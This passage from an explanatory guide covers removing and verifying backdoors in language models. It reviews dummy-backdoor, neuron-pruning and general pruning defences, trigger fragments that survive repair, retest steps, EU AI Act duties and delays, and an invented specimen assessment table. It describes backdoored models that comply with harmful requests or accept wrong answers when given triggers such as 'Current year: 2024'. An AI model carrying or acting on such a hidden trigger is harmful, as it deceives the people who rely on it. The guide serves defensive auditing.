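BEEAR's 8% came with a drop in the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left Llama about as helpful as before but lowered Mistral's score from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. The compression result also means that developers who compress a model before release can't count on compression to damage a backdoor.

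The main weakness is that the defender must guess what the attacker's backdoor makes the model do. Planting and removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users barely weakened a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The researchers ran each experiment once, on 99 harmful requests, and did not test attackers who expected this defence. They also counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. A repair that makes a model refuse too readily would score well on that measure, so a developer should also count refusals of harmless requests.

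The developer of the geography model, who already knows the trigger, could train the model to correct wrong guesses after "Quartz ledger:". A dummy backdoor is more useful to someone who suspects the same payload but has found no trigger.

### Weakening individual neurons

Another approach is to find the neurons that respond to a trigger and weaken them. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, first search for a three-token string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. They then compare each neuron's average activation with and without the string. For Llama 2, they select a neuron if a positive activation rises by more than 1 and by more than 25% (from 2 to 5, for example), or if it changes sign and moves by more than 1. The program then multiplies only the selected neurons' weights by a small factor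 (the paper gives both 0.01 and 0.1).

This affected only about 0.1% of the neurons. Averaged over five models and four attacks, the success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9% for the strings found by the search and to 2.5% for the planted triggers. The result was weaker for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, where planted triggers still worked 10.5% of the time. On the 70-billion-weight version, the rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

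Knowing the planted trigger helped Li and colleagues with their search. They kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as that trigger, a threshold nobody could calculate without knowing the trigger. Most of the strings were gibberish, and some may have been jailbreaks, but the important result is that the repair worked on the planted triggers.

None of the three papers tests the other two methods, so their success rates don't show which is best. Even simple fine-tuning gives very different results across models. In Li and colleagues' tests, it left an average attack success rate of 53% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 1% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If nobody has identified the payload, merging is the most promising of the three methods, as long as a clean base model is available.

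### When pruning removes the wrong things

*Pruning* deletes parts of a network. If a backdoor occupies a small part of the network and general ability is spread widely, pruning should remove the backdoor with little loss of general ability. *ToxScreen* tested this idea with five pruning methods, none of which targeted neurons that respond to a trigger.

For backdoors that suppress refusals, the idea partly worked. Removing half of the attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another, cut the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of the layers that process each token separately cut it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Deleting half of the individual weights cut the attack success rate to 2%, but MMLU accuracy fell to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may have been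 too damaged to carry out a harmful request. The starting rate of 21% was also low, so the experiment is weak evidence about strong backdoors.

Pruning failed to remove backdoors that make the model's tone very negative. Removing half of the heads or layers reduced the rate of negative answers from 46% to 26%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 44%. With 90% removed, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, yet the measured rate of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%. The researchers conclude that this backdoor is spread at least as widely through the model as general ability. The rise at 90% is less convincing because a language model scored the answers and may have labeled broken text as negative.

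### Why a silent trigger proves little

After a repair, the developer will test the trigger "Quartz ledger:" again, and it will probably have no effect. Part of the remaining uncertainty is statistical. If a trigger fails on all 99 test prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who could try a 3% trigger 32 times would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once.

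Other inputs may also still trigger the behaviour after a repair disables the known phrase. Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 to answer harmful requests after "Current year: 2024". The full phrase worked on 66% of 50 requests, the fragment "t year: 2024" on 70%, and "2024" alone on 54%. Iwahana and colleagues trained a Llama model with a long random string as its trigger. An unrelated made-up word, "BadMagic", produced harmful answers 33% of the time, compared with 5% for requests with nothing added.

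The model may have a second backdoor as well. Iwahana and colleagues removed three at once, but all three had the same payload.

Nor does anyone know how well these repairs survive further training. There is a discouraging parallel in *unlearning*, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best methods resist only several hundred steps of training designed to bring the knowledge back. Forgetting facts and losing a backdoor may be quite different, but a later user who fine-tunes a repaired model should test it again. A retest after repair could include these steps:

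1. Try fragments, misspellings and paraphrases of the known trigger, at different places in new prompts.
2. Repeat the original search for unknown triggers from the beginning.
3. Plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and ask someone who doesn't know the trigger to apply the same repair. If the planted backdoor survives, the repair probably can't be trusted on the original.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the repaired model briefly on ordinary data, then test the known trigger again.
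5. Repeat the tests of accuracy and safety, because the repair has changed the weights.

### What goes into the system characterisation

A repaired model has a new hash and needs a new entry in the system characterisation. The old entry should stay, with the trigger, the evidence for it and the reason for the repair, so that anyone who still has the earlier version can recognise the problem. Earlier measurements may not hold for the repaired model, for example if merging lowers its accuracy by 14 percentage points.

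Each statement in the new entry should identify the check behind it and include that check's error rate. A buyer learns much more from "The scan found 8 of 10 backdoors that we planted in copies of this model" than from "Scanned for backdoors", including that the scan misses some.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act sets requirements on data quality and data poisoning, but they apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants or grade pupils. The geography model would probably not be high-risk if pupils used it to look up capitals, but it would be if a school used it to mark exams.

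Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. Developers must also have data management practices that cover the data's origin, labelling and cleaning. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. Neither article sets a maximum error rate or minimum detection rate, or mentions faulty chips during training.

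These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

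Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document the type and origin of their training data, how they cleaned and filtered it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources. The Act exempts many free and open-source models, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. A company that downloads an open model may therefore receive none of this documentation.

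### Official advice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its provision on sharing training data with evaluators is loosely worded.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks, in 2025. It distinguishes poisoning that lowers a model's general performance from poisoning that targets particular inputs or plants a backdoor, and it describes defences and their limits. Assessors can use its terms to report which attacks a check covered. The taxonomy imposes no duty and does not cover accidental hardware faults.

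The Singapore Consensus sets research priorities for verification rather than tests that a model must pass, and it calls itself "not a policy document". It describes adversarial testing as effective but says testers sometimes miss vulnerabilities. Methods that put a numerical limit on the chance of bad behaviour are not yet practical for the most advanced models. It also says the practical value of examining a model's internal mechanisms is unclear. A statement that follows this advice would report the limits of the search and would not present the model as proven safe.

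### What developers disclose

Developers usually publish a *system card* or technical report with a major model, describing how the model behaves and how they tested it. To assess the weaknesses covered here, a reader needs to look for three separate disclosures: whether the developer searched for backdoors, how it protected and checked the data, and what hardware faults occurred.

Meta and Google have published figures for silent data corruption caused by hardware while training Llama 3 and Gemini, but the figures don't include corruption that the companies' checks missed.

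Developers disclose little about their training data, which was among the most opaque topics in the 2025 transparency index. NVIDIA signs the models it releases, but the signatures can only reveal tampering that happens after signing.

Microsoft's backdoor detection rates come from models in which its researchers planted backdoors, and Anthropic's work on 250 poisoned documents used models trained for the experiment. Readers can't tell from either result whether a company searched the models it sells for backdoors, or what it found, though such research is easy to mistake for disclosure about a product.

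If a system card doesn't mention a backdoor search, the developer may have skipped it, or done it and kept the result private. An assessor should therefore write "not disclosed" rather than "not done", and ask the developer whether it ran one.

### A specimen statement

The model and all the results in the following statement are invented. The statement continues the geography model example, in which the developer has gone back to the base model and retrained it without the suspect contractor's data.

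AtlasHelper 1.1, assessed on 1 October 2026, is a language model that answers pupils' geography questions. It is not for marking exams. The developer fine-tuned it from a signed open base model on 95,000 questions and answers. They withdrew version 1.0 because the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made it accept users' wrong guesses, and removed all 5,000 examples that came from the contractor who supplied the phrase. The assessor had the weights, the fine-tuning data and the records of the fine-tuning run, but no pretraining data. The assessor knows of no backdoor in version 1.1. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

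| Claim | Check | Measured error or uncertainty | Not tested | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These are the assessed files | Compared all hashes with the signed list | No error rate measured | Whether someone stole the signing key | At every installation |
| About 2% of the fine-tuning answers are wrong | Looked up 1,000 random answers in an atlas; 20 were wrong | 1.3% to 3.1%, before allowing for missed errors; the reviewer caught 27 of 30 errors added as a test | Pretraining data | When the data changes |
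| The declared data and code produced these weights, and no chip fault altered them | Repeated the whole fine-tuning run on a second machine, with operations in a fixed order; the hashes matched | No error rate measured; a fault common to both machines would escape | The base model's training; the machines that run the finished model | After any retraining, or if the maker reports a flaw in these chips |
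| The model answers 88% of questions correctly | Asked 500 questions with no exact copy in the fine-tuning data | 85% to 91% | Reworded copies; overlap with pretraining data | After any change to the weights |
| "Quartz ledger:" no longer works | Asked 300 new questions with wrong guesses; the model accepted none | True rate probably below 1% | Every possible variant of the phrase | After any change to the weights |
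| The search found no other trigger that makes the model accept wrong guesses | Compared the weights with clean fine-tunes; tried every single token and the strings the model repeats from memory | Found 8 of 10 backdoors planted in copies (49% to 94%); flagged 1 of 40 clean models (0.4% to 13%) | Triggers based on a topic, style or situation; other payloads; backdoors inherited from the base model | After any change to the weights, when a better scanner appears, or after an unexplained wrong answer |
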